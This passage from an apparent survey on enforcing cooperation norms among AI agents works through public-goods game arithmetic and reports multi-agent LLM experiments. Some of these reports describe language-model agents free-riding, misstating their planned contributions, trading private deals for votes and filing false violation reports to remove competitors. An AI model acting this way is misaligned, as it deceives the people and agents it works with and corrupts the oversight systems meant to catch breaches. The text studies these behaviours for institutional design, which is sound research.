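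Some agents may contribute but leave the excluding to others. Suppose a group contains one defector, and an agent that excludes it gives up 1 point and nets 9. A contributor that excludes nobody nets 10 if another agent excludes the defector, but only 6 if nobody does. On average, it does better than the excluder only if another agent excludes the defector more than three-quarters of the time, so excluders can persist as long as a few defectors keep turning up. Sasaki and Uchida found that when defectors were fined instead of excluded, punishers gradually gave way to contributors that didn't punish, and then defectors took over.

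These results assume that agents spend almost no points to spot defectors. If excluders have to spend points on monitoring, plain contributors outperform them and full cooperation is no longer stable. Exclusion also has to take fewer points in larger groups. With ten agents in the project, the limit for a lone excluder falls from 2.5 points per exclusion to about 1.1.

Agents can exclude a defector even if no operator controls access. Perreau de Pinninck, Sierra and Schorlemmer (2006), in *Friends No More*, simulated networks of 100 agents that found partners through their neighbours and then played a prisoner's dilemma. Some agents always defected. Enforcers blocked any agent that had defected against them, stopped introducing it to their neighbours, and warned the agents that had connected them to it. Violations fell as more agents enforced the norm. Blocking worked best in tree-shaped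 networks, probably because a tree has only one route between any two agents, so one enforcer can cut off a whole branch. Complete ostracism was not always possible, even though enforcers lost nothing by blocking and defectors couldn't form new links.

If the four signers cannot exclude the refuser, they can take away its 16 points only by ending their own contributions, and each signer would then lose its own net gain of 6 points.

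### Carrying on without the refuser

The signers may put up with the refuser. In the repeated version of the project, the four signers can ignore it and apply the grim trigger only to one another, so that they all stop contributing for good if one of the four withholds.

Each of the four then earns 6 points per round by contributing, or 12 points once by withholding. With δ again the probability of another round, contributing is at least as good if

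6/(1 − δ) ≥ 12, which means δ ≥ 1/2.

The same calculation gives the other rows of the table.

| Agents that refuse | Each contributor nets per round | A contributor that withholds gets once | Lowest δ | Expected rounds at that δ |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 10 | 16 | 3/8 | 1.6 |
| 1 | 6 | 12 | 1/2 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 8 | 3/4 | 4 |
| 3 | −2 | 4 | None | – |

Each refusal reduces what the remaining agents gain from cooperating, and makes cooperation more fragile because they have less to lose if it ends. With three refusers, the two contributors lose points in every round, so no number of future rounds can make up for the loss.

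The group also has to decide which agent's defection it will tolerate. A rule that tolerates any one defector gives all five agents a reason to defect first, because the tolerated defector earns 16 points per round instead of 6. But under a rule that tolerates no defectors, the other four each lose the 6 points they could still have earned. Szolnoki and Chen (2015), in *Benefits of tolerance in public goods games*, modelled agents that cooperate until the number of defectors reaches a limit and then leave for a small guaranteed payoff. Tolerant agents keep more of the gains from cooperation, but defectors can survive alongside them.

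Intolerance of defectors works better when agents have fixed neighbours than when they mix freely. In the simulations of *Conditional strategies and the evolution of cooperation in spatial public goods games* (2012), some agents stopped contributing as soon as their group contained one defector. They formed a layer around the defectors, who then had nobody to exploit and gradually died out. In a freely mixing population, this kind of strategy could not prevent cooperation from collapsing.

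Agents that can't remove a defector may be able to leave it. *Defectors' intolerance of others promotes cooperation in the repeated public goods game* (Křivan and Cressman, 2020) models groups that break up when any member opts out, after which the members join new groups at random. If pairs multiply their contributions by *r* and split up whenever someone defects, cooperators can survive alongside defectors once cooperating pairs expect to stay together for more than 1/(*r* − 1)² rounds, which is four rounds when *r* = 1.5. Universal defection also remains stable.

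Cooperation did even better when defectors refused to stay with cooperators, because agents then ended up with others of their own kind. A selfish non-signer would stay with cooperators, since it benefits from their cooperation. Agents that depend on a single server also can't leave, because they have nowhere else to go.

### Requiring a minimum number of signers

The agents can also agree on a participation threshold, a number of signers below which the agreement binds nobody. Requiring all five to sign makes every signature decisive, which removes the reward for refusing. But it also gives every agent a veto, including any agent that objects to the norm or whose owner never authorised it to sign.

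An agreement that needs three signers can hold even if two of five agents refuse to sign, because no agent would gain by changing its choice. With exactly three signers, each signer nets 2 points and each outsider gets 12. If a signer leaves, only two remain, so the agreement is cancelled and the agent that left gets 0. If an outsider joins, it becomes the fourth signer and drops from 12 points to 6.

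The table shows that each threshold from three to five produces a stable group of exactly that size.

| Threshold | Each signer nets | A signer that leaves gets | Each outsider gets | An outsider that joins gets | All five together |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 3 | 2 | 0 | 12 | 6 | 30 |
| 4 | 6 | 0 | 16 | 10 | 40 |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | – | – | 50 |

A higher threshold leads to a better outcome if enough agents sign, but fewer refusals are then enough to make the agreement fail. A group that expects one agent to be unable to sign should therefore choose a threshold of four rather than five. With a threshold of three, two agents could stay out, and since the agent unable to sign would be one of them, only one other could free-ride.

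The signers may also be tempted to lower a high threshold. If the threshold is five and only four agents sign, those four could go ahead anyway and net 6 points each instead of nothing. A selfish fifth agent that expects this will refuse to sign. One of the remaining four could then drop out as well, expecting the last three to prefer 2 points each to nothing. No further agent would drop out, because the two left would lose 2 points each by going ahead. Signers therefore have no reason to ignore a threshold of three, but a higher one needs some way to hold them to it, such as a mediator that carries out its published plan.

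Reaching the threshold of signatures also doesn't guarantee that every signer will contribute. In the smallest stable group, which has three signers, if even one withholds and faces no penalty, it gets 8 points and the two honest signers lose 2 each.

Han, Pereira and Lenaerts (2016), in *Emergence of Cooperation in Group Interactions*, found that more agents should have to sign before an agreement takes effect when the dilemma is harsher or the agreement takes more resources to arrange. They also point out that most international treaties, especially global ones, take effect before every negotiating country has ratified them.

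### Whether people accept a partial agreement

Kosfeld, Okada and Riedl (2009), in *Institution Formation in Public Goods Games*, tested whether people will form a group that others can refuse to join. According to the 2006 working-paper version, earlier experiments either excluded free-riders or applied the chosen rule to everyone. Members of the Kyoto Protocol, the climate treaty that the United States declined to join, could not realistically keep outside countries from benefiting from lower emissions or force them to join.

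The game has three stages. Players first say whether they are willing to join an organisation that punishes members for contributing less than everything they have. The willing players then learn how many of them there are and vote on whether to form the organisation, and a single "no" stops it. Finally, everyone decides how much to contribute, and the organisation can't punish non-members.

Each player starts with *w* points, and every point contributed returns *a* points to each player. An organisation with *s* members and a total cost of *c* is worth forming if

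*asw* − *c*/*s* > *w*.

The left side is what a member ends up with if only members contribute, and the right side is what everyone keeps if nobody does. In the five-agent project, *a* is 0.4, *w* is 10 and *c* is 0, so *s* must be above 2.5 and the smallest worthwhile organisation has three members, as in the threshold example. Kosfeld and colleagues prove that this smallest size is the only one at which every player would be strictly worse off by changing its decision. Larger organisations can also be equilibria, but only if their members would reject smaller ones that still benefit them.

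In the experiment, groups of four people played 20 rounds. Each person received 20 points per round, and an organisation cost its members 2 points in total. Members automatically contributed everything. In one version, each contributed point returned 0.4 points to every player, so an organisation needed at least three members for them to benefit. In the other, it returned 0.65 points, so two were enough. The table shows how often the willing players formed the organisation.

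| Players willing to join | Return of 0.4 | Return of 0.65 |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0% | 28% |
| 2 | 3% | 38% |
| 3 | 23% | 37% |
| 4 | 69% | 91% |

Players mostly rejected partial organisations, including those that theory predicts they would accept. Of the organisations they did form, 83% included all four players in the first version and 68% in the second. Kosfeld and colleagues attribute this to a dislike of unequal outcomes. With the lower return, a member of a three-person organisation would earn about 23.3 points, while a free-riding outsider would earn 44.

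But players also lost less by rejecting the organisation than the theory assumes. When no organisation formed in the first version, they still contributed 4.2 points on average. If everyone gave that amount, each would end up with about 22.5 points, less than 1 point below what a member of a three-person organisation would get. The players also stayed together for 20 rounds, so they may have rejected a partial organisation to push the fourth player into joining later, which would have left each of them with 31.5 points per round. The experiment doesn't separate these motives from a concern for fairness.

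With the lower return, the option to form an organisation raised average contributions from 5.0 to 10.6 points. With the higher return, they rose only from 12.4 to 14.1, which could be due to chance. Failed attempts to form an organisation may even have reduced contributions in the higher-return version. People contributed 8.5 points after a failed attempt, compared with 12.4 when they never had the option, although the evidence for this difference is weak.

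An AI agent that only maximises its own points should accept a three-member group more readily than these people did. But its owner may object to supporting a free-rider, as these people did, and instruct the agent to refuse.

### Restricting the refuser's share

Many shared goods fall between fully open and fully closed. A server's operator may be unable to keep an agent out but still able to slow its requests. Reducing a non-signer's share this way is called restriction.

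When the other four agents sign, the fifth gets 16 points by refusing and 10 by signing. If the signers can cut its 16 points by more than 37.5%, refusing leaves it with less than 10, so it does better to sign. When only three others have signed, an agent gets 12 points by refusing and 6 by signing, so the cut has to exceed 50%. With two other signers, it gets 8 by refusing and 2 by signing, so the cut has to exceed 75%. A 40% cut could therefore keep all five agents signed, but it couldn't get a group of two or three signers to grow.

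These fractions match the lowest values of δ in repeated play. In both cases, the agent saves 6 points by withholding and risks losing some of what it gets from the others' contributions.

The calculation so far treats the withheld points as wasted, but the signers may be able to keep them. *Avoiding or Restricting Defectors in Public Goods Games?* (Han, Pereira and Lenaerts, 2014) models this case by extending the proposers of the 2013 agreement model to groups. An avoiding proposer goes ahead only if everyone accepts, so the threshold is the whole group. A restricting proposer always goes ahead, but gives up additional payoff to limit each refuser to a fraction ψ of a signer's share.

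If *k* of *N* agents contribute *c* each, the project multiplies contributions by *r*, and the others refuse, then each signer receives

*rkc*/(*k* + ψ(*N* − *k*)),

and each refuser receives ψ times that amount. With four signers in the five-agent project and ψ = 1/2, a signer receives about 17.8 points and nets 7.8. The refuser gets 8.9, so it would do better to sign and net 10. The signers are also better off than the 6 points they would net without restriction, provided that restricting the refuser costs each of them less than 1.8.

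Whether restricting proposers spread through a population is a harder test, because they must also do well in groups with few signers. In a large population, they have the advantage over refusers if

Σ *rkc*(1 − ψ)/(*k* + ψ(*N* − *k*)) ≥ (*N* − *r*)*c* + *F*(ε_P + ε_R),

where the sum runs from *k* = 1 to *N* − 1. The left side adds up how much more a signer receives than a refuser in each possible mixed group. On the right, ε_P is the cost of arranging the agreement, ε_R is the cost of restriction, and *F* = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*N* accounts for proposers splitting both costs.

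In the five-agent project with no such costs, the condition holds if ψ is below about 0.43. Restricting proposers do better than avoiding proposers only if ψ is below about 0.31. If arranging the agreement and restricting refusers cost 2.5 points each, this limit drops to about 0.2. If restriction costs more than about 17.5 points, avoidance does better even when restriction shuts refusers out completely and arranging the agreement is free.

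A weak restriction is therefore of little use in this example. It can be enough if the project is more productive, since the limit on ψ rises towards 1 as *r* increases. If restriction has no effect, Han and colleagues find that proposers should always refuse to play with non-signers.

Larger groups favour restriction. If each agent has an independent 10% chance of refusing, all five agents in a small group sign 59% of the time, but a group of 50 reaches full agreement only about 0.5% of the time. Proposers that avoid non-signers would hardly ever go ahead in the larger group, while proposers that restrict them still can, and can split the burden of restriction among more signers. But the model treats that burden as fixed, however many agents refuse. If an operator has to identify and slow down each refuser separately, the burden could grow with the group and cancel some of this advantage.

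### Linking the norm to another good

Some goods can't be withheld from non-signers. A country outside a climate treaty benefits from lower emissions just as members do. The signers may still control something else that the non-signer wants, and they can make access to it conditional on following the norm. This is called issue linkage.

Suppose the four signers also supply the fifth agent with data worth *L* points to it in each round, and stop if it refuses to sign. Refusing then earns it 16 − *L* instead of 16, so it does better by signing if *L* is above 6. This threshold stays the same when fewer agents have signed, because withholding always saves an agent 6 points. Even a few signers can therefore use linkage effectively if they control the second good.

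Withholding the second good can hurt the signers too. If each signer gains 3 points from exchanging data with the fifth agent, ending the exchange lowers each signer's total from 9 points to 6. The threat may still be worth making, since each signer gains 4 points if the fifth agent gives in and contributes. But if the fifth agent clearly never will, the signers would do better to resume the exchange, and a refuser that expects them to resume has little reason to give in.

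Environmental treaties use trade in this way. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, under which countries phase out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, bars members from trading those chemicals with non-members. Virtually every country has joined, which is consistent with linkage working, but other factors may also have contributed. Members gave poorer countries money to comply, and manufacturers found substitutes for the chemicals. Han and colleagues note that trade restrictions against non-participants are widespread in international treaties and that countries may get around them.

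An online marketplace could try the same approach by admitting only agents whose owners respect websites' limits on automated requests. This would pressure owners who earn more from the marketplace than from ignoring the limits, but not those who can sell just as easily elsewhere.

### Non-signers that help or harm the project

So far, the refuser has taken a share of the project's payout without changing the total. If it also drains *D* points before the project pays out, four signers net (80 − *D*)/5 − 10 each, which is still better than no project if *D* is below 30. With three signers and two such refusers, the signers would do better to stop if each refuser drained more than 5 points.

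*Non-participant externalities reshape the evolution of altruistic punishment* (Song, Shen and colleagues, 2025) studied outsiders that affect a project without taking a share of it. Agents could contribute 1 point to a shared pot, contribute and also pay to fine defectors, defect, or stay out for a fixed payoff. Each agent that stayed out could add or remove up to 1 point from the pot.

When agents earned 1 point for staying out, punishers (agents that fined defectors) came to dominate if the project at least doubled contributions and outsiders had no effect. A multiplier of about 1.4 was enough if each outsider added a point, but it had to exceed 3 if each removed a point. With contributions tripled, the population consisted of punishers 86% of the time when outsiders had no effect, but only 13% when each outsider removed a point. Most agents stayed out when outsiders did this harm.

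Helpful outsiders can also let defectors take over completely, as happened when staying out earned only 0.5 points and each outsider added a full point. In a group of two defectors and three helpful outsiders, the defectors split 3 points and get 1.5 each, more than they would get by staying out. Without this help they would get nothing, so staying out would be more attractive, defectors would become less common, and contributors could return. When outsiders were harmful, they left even less for defectors, and punishers still prevailed.

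Restriction can't deter damaging outsiders like these because they take no share, but linkage could still work if they want something else from the signers. With helpful outsiders, signers need to be careful about what triggers a restriction. In the five-agent project, an agent that refuses to sign but contributes its 10 points anyway leaves all five with 10 points each. If the signers cut its share for not signing, they may lose a contribution worth 4 points to each of them.

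## Sanctions and who pays for them

Signers that can't exclude a refuser can still try to make refusing less worthwhile through sanctions. A sanction is a penalty that others impose on an agent for breaking a norm. Unlike a restriction, it can also take away points that the agent earned elsewhere.

An agent gains 6 points by withholding its contribution from the five-agent project. If the others detect this with probability *q* and then take *F* points from the agent, it expects to lose *qF*. The threat deters it if

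*qF* > 6.

If the others catch half of all breaches, the penalty has to exceed 12 points. If they catch one in ten, it has to exceed 60, which may be more than the agent has. If they can take only the 16 points that a lone defector earns from the project, they need to catch more than 37.5% of breaches.

The others may also penalise a contributor by mistake. If this happens with probability *e*, the condition becomes (*q* − *e*)*F* > 6. When the others catch half of all breaches and wrongly penalise 10% of contributors, the penalty has to exceed 15 points, and contributors lose at least 1.5 points per round on average to mistaken penalties. Larger penalties can make up for poor detection, but contributors then lose more from each mistake.

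Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues want institutions to set sanctions so that complying is every agent's best choice "regardless of internal preferences". The formula supports this only for agents that care about the points they would lose. An agent that objects to the norm on principle may accept the penalty, and an agent that has misread the norm doesn't know that it faces a penalty.

### Leaving the punishment to someone else

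An agent that punishes another also loses points, as in Sasaki and Uchida's model. If it has to give up 1 point to take 3 from the other agent, it gives up 2 points to impose a penalty of 6.

An agent can gain by punishing a defector if the game is repeated. Suppose there is a 75% chance of another round, and a 6-point penalty is enough to make the defector contribute in it. Each of the other four agents would gain 4 points if that round takes place, so each expects to gain 3 on average. The agent that punishes gives up 2 points to do so and expects a net gain of 1, while the three second-order free-riders, which leave the punishing to that agent, expect to gain 3 each.

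If the four decide separately, each may wait for another to act. Let *p* be the probability that each of them punishes. Punishing is worth 1 point for certain, and waiting is worth 3 points unless none of the other three punishes. The two choices are equally good when

3[1 − (1 − *p*)³] = 1,

which gives a *p* of about 13%. In this equilibrium, nobody punishes the defector 58% of the time, even though any of the four would gain by doing it alone. The agents could also penalise those that fail to punish, but somebody would have to pay for that as well.

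If the refuser will never change, the four signers would spend 2 points between them every round to punish it, and each would net 5.5 points instead of 6. They might still punish it to discourage one another from following its example.

### Peers, a prepaid fund or a central enforcer

Peer punishment needs no organisation and uses no resources while everyone complies. But four agents acting separately may all punish the same breach, taking 24 points when 6 would be enough, or they may all wait for another agent to act. They can also use penalties to settle grudges, and the target knows who punished it and can retaliate.

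The agents could instead pay into a common fund before each round. If the four signers pay half a point each, that funds one penalty of 6 points. The others can see who hasn't paid before anyone breaks the main norm, and a small penalty is enough to deter nonpayment because it saves only half a point. But agents pay even when nobody defects. Unless they carried unused points forward, they would pay 40 points over 20 rounds with a single breach, compared with 2 points for one act of peer punishment.

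A central enforcer can apply the same penalty to every breach and avoid punishing anyone twice for the same one. In the simulated market that Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues studied, a program did this at no cost to the firms. Harré (2025) points out in *From Firms to Computation* that outside a simulation, such a system has to pay for monitoring, enforcement, coordination and updating its rules. A central enforcer's mistakes can also affect every agent at once, and an enforcer with its own interests may sell favours.

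Experiments with people suggest that second-order free-riding is less of an obstacle than the calculation for selfish agents implies. Contributions to a public good typically start fairly high and fall over repeated rounds. Fehr and Gächter (2000) showed that contributions held up when players could pay to punish one another. Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach (2006) then let people choose in each round between a group with sanctions and one without. Many avoided the sanctions at first, but by the final rounds 92.9% chose the group with them.

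Economists have also observed antisocial punishment, in which people punish those who contributed generously. They may want revenge for an earlier penalty or resent looking selfish by comparison. In the deterrence formula, antisocial punishment raises *e*, as mistaken penalties do, and so makes contributing less attractive.

### Language models that choose whether to have sanctions

*Corrupted by Reasoning* adapted Gürerk and colleagues' experiment for language models. Seven agents running on the same model played 15 rounds. In each round, each agent chose a group with sanctions or one without, then contributed up to 20 tokens to that group's pool. The group's members split 1.6 times the total equally. Members of the group with sanctions could then spend up to 20 more tokens, each of which either added 1 token to another member's payoff or removed 3.

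Each agent would get 52 tokens per round if everyone contributed everything and nobody punished, and 40 if nobody contributed. In a single group of seven, an agent gains about 15.4 tokens by withholding all 20, so the other six can cancel its gain by spending one punishment token each.

The researchers gave the agents no explicit goal and didn't let them talk. The table covers nine model configurations. In the table, an agent is a free-rider in any round in which it contributed 5 tokens or fewer.

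| Model | Average contribution | Chose sanctions | Free-riders | Punishments per reward | Average payoff |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0% | 0.06 | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o mini | 14.9 | 58.9% | 0% | 0.50 | 41.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98.5% | 0% | 0.05 | 45.7 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 97.5% | 0% | 0.00 | 48.1 |
| o3-mini, high reasoning | 12.6 | 70.5% | 29.5% | 0.88 | 37.0 |
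| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 11.1 | 100% | 0% | 0.71 | 41.5 |
| o3-mini, low reasoning | 9.3 | 42.9% | 7.2% | 0.22 | 43.7 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 47.6% | 51.4% | 0.08 | 43.5 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28.0% | 69.3% | 0.60 | 39.8 |

The four models that don't reason at length before answering became more cooperative over time or stayed highly cooperative. o1-mini increasingly defected and left the group with sanctions, until its contributions collapsed. o3-mini at low and medium reasoning stuck to roughly 10 tokens whatever happened. o1-preview and o3-mini at high reasoning swung between cooperating and defecting, but the researchers could afford only one run of each, compared with five for the others.

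The agents also explained their decisions, and GPT-4o classified the explanations. The cooperative models appealed to cooperation in 91.5% of their explanations for contributions, compared with 28.1% for models that showed the defecting pattern. The cooperative models mentioned free-riding 0.1% of the time, compared with 28.3% for the defecting models.

Llama matched the average human contribution of 18.3 tokens, but people used 1.66 punishments for every reward, while every model gave more rewards than punishments. The cooperative models may not have needed the threat of punishment, since Llama still contributed 18.8 tokens when the researchers weakened each punishment token to remove only 1 token. When they raised the multiplier from 1.6 to 2.5, o1-mini contributed even less, although it then lost less on each token contributed. The researchers ran each of these checks only once.

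Punishment can also cancel the gains from cooperation. A reward moves one token from one agent to another, but a punishment destroys one of the punisher's tokens and three of its target's. At its average contribution, Llama would have earned about 51 tokens per round without punishment. It earned 46.8, less than GPT-4o, which contributed 5 fewer tokens but almost never punished. o3-mini at high reasoning earned 37 tokens per round, less than it would have earned if every agent had kept its tokens and neither rewarded nor punished the others.

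These results don't cover a non-signer that the others can't exclude from the shared benefits. An agent that chose the group without sanctions gave up its share of the other group's pool, whereas the refuser in the five-agent project still gets its share.

### Managers with the power to punish

In *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker*, one agent in each group of five acted as manager and saw every contribution, while the workers saw only the total. In each round, the manager could spend up to 10 tokens on punishments and 10 on rewards, and each token spent removed or added 3. Some groups had a permanent manager, some rotated the role, and others held an election every five rounds. The researchers told all the agents to maximise their own earnings.

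The study concludes that enforcement gets defectors to cooperate, because Grok and Qwen rarely contributed on their own and did so much more often under a manager. But the groups with managers could also exchange messages, and messages alone had nearly the same effect. The table shows how often agents in single-model groups contributed anything.

| Model | No messages or manager | Messages, no manager | Messages and a manager |
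|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Grok 3 | 4.5–16% | 95% | 100% |
| Qwen Plus | 0% | 62% | 56–76% |

Groups of mixed models give better evidence for the manager's effect, since their agents could exchange messages with or without one. With an elected manager, agents contributed in 99% to 100% of cases. Without one, the rate fell to between 80.5% and 90% in the five mixes that included Qwen, and stayed at 99.5% in the one that didn't. Four Claude agents kept a single Qwen agent cooperating without a manager. The study's interpretation is that peers can contain one defector but not two. But the rate fell to 85.5% in a mix where Qwen was the only model that had defected on its own, so the result may depend on which models surround the defector.

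Törnberg (2026), in *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI*, proposes running matched populations of agents under different institutions. By changing only the form of enforcement, researchers could separate its effect from the effect of messages and compare managers directly with peer punishment and a common fund.

Paying the manager a salary of 5 tokens per round led more agents to privately offer deals for votes. Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok began offering them, Claude and Qwen offered more than before, and GPT-4o offered none. Agents kept only 18% of the deals that the researchers could trace from vote to reward. Some deals may still have helped the group, because Claude offered many and its groups earned the most.

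Secret punishment may also affect how honest agents are. When agents couldn't see who had punished them or why, the share of Grok's messages that misstated its planned contribution rose from 0% to 4.3%, and GPT-4o's share rose from 0% to 2.4%. Qwen misstated its plans about 21% of the time in both conditions. The study has only a few trials per condition and no estimates of variance, so the small increases could be due to chance.

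Elections rarely removed a manager. Groups running on one model kept their manager in all 27 elections, and mixed groups replaced theirs in 4 of 48. Voters may have had little reason to want a change, since most agents were already contributing. A better test of elections would give voters a manager that punished unfairly.

### Agreeing on what counts as a breach

Suppose the four contributors each plan to take 1.5 points from anyone that withholds, for a total penalty of 6. If two of them think the fifth agent had a valid excuse for withholding, it loses only 3 points and still profits. The two that punished it may then look like aggressors to the two that didn't.

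*Normative Modules* (Sarkar, Blair and colleagues, 2024) describes punishment as a coordination problem. Many patterns of punishment could sustain cooperation in repeated play, but the agents have to settle on the same one. They can do so if they all follow one source, such as a court or a group of elders, that classifies acts as punishable or not. An agent then has little reason to use its own classification, because it expects the others to punish by the shared one. A newcomer has to work out which source the group actually follows.

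Sarkar and colleagues added a GPT-4 agent to a simulated farming community where chieftains announced which fruit to harvest. The other farmers followed fixed programs and criticised anyone who broke their norm. One version of the agent had an extra module that estimated whether the community and each chieftain would criticise an action. It gave more weight to chieftains whose views matched the community's.

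When five farmers ignored the only chieftain, the newcomer with the module learned to ignore the chieftain too, while the newcomer without it often kept obeying. With only one other farmer, even the newcomer with the module sometimes followed the wrong source. When there were several chieftains and the farmers followed one of them, the newcomer with the module complied at least 90% of the time in every setting. The researchers ran each setting three times. Criticism was the only sanction, and they didn't model any loss to the agent giving it, so the experiment tests whether an agent can find the norm but not whether it would enforce the norm at a loss to itself.

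A group can also vote on its norm. *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (Gupta, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) describes simulated agents that shared a fishery and could give up some of their own payoff to punish one another. The first simulations used simple programmed agents, which sometimes inspected a random peer and could punish it for catching more than the group's limit. When the researchers switched off punishment after 15 rounds, cooperation declined and the fish ran out sooner.

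They then replaced the programs with language models, which weren't told how their actions affected their payoffs. Each agent proposed a norm in plain language, and the group voted. Each agent then decided for itself whom to punish, based on summaries of a few peers' conduct. In a comparison of three models, groups that could vote but not learn from more successful peers lasted 27.1 rounds on average, out of a possible 50. Groups that could only learn from peers lasted 17.6 rounds, and groups that could do neither lasted 16.2.

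Voting seems to have helped most when agents started with selfish norms. In that condition, groups that could only vote lasted 38.2 rounds. But voting did little for GPT-4o, whose groups lasted 16.7 rounds with voting alone. Gupta and colleagues didn't switch off punishment for the language models, so only the simulations with programmed agents test the effect of punishment.

### Retaliation and graduated sanctions

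Guzman Piedrahita, Jin and colleagues warn in the position paper *Multi-Agent AI Systems Need Institutional Design, Not Just Model-Level Alignment* (2026) that groups of AI agents may suffer punishment cascades, in which one sanction provokes another, and fail to repair relations afterwards. In the five-agent project, the group loses 10 points when an agent withholds its contribution. It loses another 8 if a second agent punishes the defector, who loses 6 points while the punisher gives up 2. If the defector retaliates with the same penalty, the two sanctions together remove 16 points, more than the original breach did.

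Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues want sanctions that are proportional, reversible, and that agents can understand and regard as legitimate, rather than more punishment. They propose experiments on this but don't report how often agents retaliate. *Corrupted by Reasoning* can't show lasting feuds between individual agents either, because its agents got new labels every round.

Graduated sanctions, which start mild and increase with the seriousness or number of breaches, are one way to keep penalties proportional. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom included them among eight principles she drew from communities that had managed shared resources successfully. Harré applies the idea to a prisoner's dilemma in which the payoffs are years in jail. Defecting saves a player one year, whatever the other player does. An institution counts each player's defections, *k*, and adds λ*k* years to the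 sentence when the player defects. Once λ*k* is greater than 1, cooperating is always better.

In the five-agent project, the penalty could be 2 points for the first breach, 4 for the second and so on. If the others detect every breach, an agent gains 4 points from its first breach, 2 from its second and nothing from its third. Harré argues that agents that plan ahead will avoid even the early breaches because each one increases later penalties. But those increases only affect an agent that breaks the norm again, so a selfish agent could still break it twice, gain 6 points and then comply.

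The mild start mainly helps agents that make mistakes or are wrongly accused. If the group wrongly penalises an honest agent in 10% of rounds, the agent loses only 2 points for the first error. After 50 rounds, it will have about five false breaches on its record and will lose 12 points for the next. The record should therefore fade with time, as Harré suggests. But if nine clean rounds erase a breach, a selfish agent can withhold in every tenth round and gain 4 points each time. The other agents would each lose an average of 0.4 points per round, which seems acceptable to avoid ruining honest agents over a few errors.

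Graduated sanctions don't prevent cascades by themselves. If two agents each treat the other's penalty as a new breach, the penalties keep growing. Somebody has to decide which agent broke the norm first, so Ostrom's principles include quick, low-cost ways to resolve conflicts. Resolving a conflict is harder with a non-signer, which may accept neither the norm nor the judge, and may treat even a 2-point penalty as an attack.

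## Agents that report one another

Sanctions deter breaches only if somebody can detect them. Five agents can watch one another, but a platform with thousands of agents would need a monitor that reads everything they do, and much of that activity may happen outside the operator's view. The agents already see one another's posts, prices and catches as part of their work. In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, Ye and Steinhardt (2026) therefore tested systems in which agents report breaches and the platform acts on the reports.

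A breach leads to a penalty only if another agent sees it, recognises it and decides to report it. The report then has to reach somebody who reads it, judges it correctly and has the power to act. Each step leaves some breaches unpunished. If peers notice 80% of breaches and report half of those, and a checker confirms three-quarters of the reports, only 30% of breaches lead to a penalty. In the five-agent project, the penalty would then have to exceed 6/0.3 = 20 points to deter an agent from withholding.

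Agents can fail to report violations without meaning any harm. In Ye and Steinhardt's pilot runs of a chatbot competition, agents focused on their own answers and rarely reported even obvious violations, so the researchers added a reminder to the prompt. Reporting took no effort in these experiments. If it did, agents could also leave it to others, as they can with punishment.

### Three environments, half compliant and half not

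Each simulation lasted up to 15 rounds, and in every round an agent could report any of the others and give a reason. In the marketing environment, 16 to 64 agents advertised products on a social network, and 64 simulated users could each vote for the post they liked best. In the chatbot environment, pairs of agents answered the same request, and five simulated users chose the better answer. Ye and Steinhardt adapted the norms from Meta's advertising policies and OpenAI's usage policies, which forbid things like deceptive claims and help with illegal acts.

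The fishery was a variant of GovSim in which 4 to 20 agents shared a lake that held up to 3,000 fish. An agent could catch up to 100 fish per round. The *P* fish left in the lake then grew in number by

0.3 × *P* × (1 − *P*/3,000).

The fish stock grew fastest, by 225 fish per round, when 1,500 were left, so 20 agents could then take about 11 each without shrinking it. The fishery collapsed if fewer than 100 fish remained after a catch. Under the norms, agents were supposed to fish sustainably and report their catches honestly.

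Half the agents in each population were meant to comply with the norms and half were not. In the main experiments, both halves used versions of the open model Qwen3-Next-80B. Ye and Steinhardt made some of the non-compliant agents by fine-tuning the model on 20,000 examples of bad advice and insecure code, none of which concerned advertising, chatbot competitions or fishing. Earlier research had found that such narrow training can make a model misbehave in unrelated tasks. The compliant agents in these runs received equivalent training on good advice and secure code, to control for the effects of fine-tuning itself. Every fine-tuned agent still had instructions to follow the norms.

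In other runs, a prompt made the agents non-compliant. The mildest version told them to win at all costs and ignore ethics, but didn't mention reports. A stronger version hinted that they could use the enforcement system to remove competitors, and the strongest told them outright to. The compliant agents received a friendly prompt that asked them to report violations.

### When every report removes an agent

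Ye and Steinhardt began with a rule that removed any agent as soon as another reported it. A removed agent earned nothing for the rest of the run. When the non-compliant agents were fine-tuned, this rule removed compliant agents nearly as fast as violators in the marketing and chatbot environments.

The fine-tuned agents started to use reports against their competitors, although nobody had trained them to. One marketing agent planned to report another because the other's product "seems to be a direct competitor to mine". The researchers found the same pattern with a different model, GPT-OSS-120B. In the marketing environment, more of the narrow training led to more false reports, but the number of competitors made no clear difference.

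The simulated users in the marketing environment cast at most 64 votes per round, however many agents are left. Sixteen agents can average up to 4 votes each, and 15 agents can average about 4.3. An agent therefore gains by removing any competitor, whether or not that competitor has broken a norm.

In the fishery, an agent gains most by removing those that catch too much, so the fine-tuned agents, still acting out of self-interest, had reason to report accurately. They reported mostly real violators, and the rule removed violators faster than compliant agents.

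The five-agent project is more like the fishery. Suppose one agent withholds and, contrary to the usual assumption, the group can remove a member. If the four contributors removed the refuser, they would net 10 points each instead of 6. If a false report led the group to remove a contributor instead, the other three would net only 5 each, and even the refuser's payout would fall, from 16 points to 15.

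This protection works only if agents act on their interests. In the fishery, agents given the win-at-all-costs prompt filed false reports indiscriminately, and within three rounds those reports had removed most of the population.

### From checking reports to scoring reporters

Ye and Steinhardt compared Naive, their name for the rule that removes every reported agent, with four alternatives. In all four alternatives, a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, checks reports by reading the norms, the stated reason and the target's actions over the last three rounds. The platform removes the target only if the model finds a clear violation.

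Under Checked, the simplest alternative, the platform checks every report. This filters out many false ones, but an agent loses nothing when its report fails and can file another in the next round. The platform also has to pay for every check.

Backfire removes the reporter if the checker rejects its report. This soon removes agents that file many false reports, but it also removes an honest agent that makes one mistake or whose accurate report the checker wrongly rejects.

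RepVote gives each agent a reliability score based on its past reports:

ρ = (2 + *v*)/(3 + *v* + *f*),

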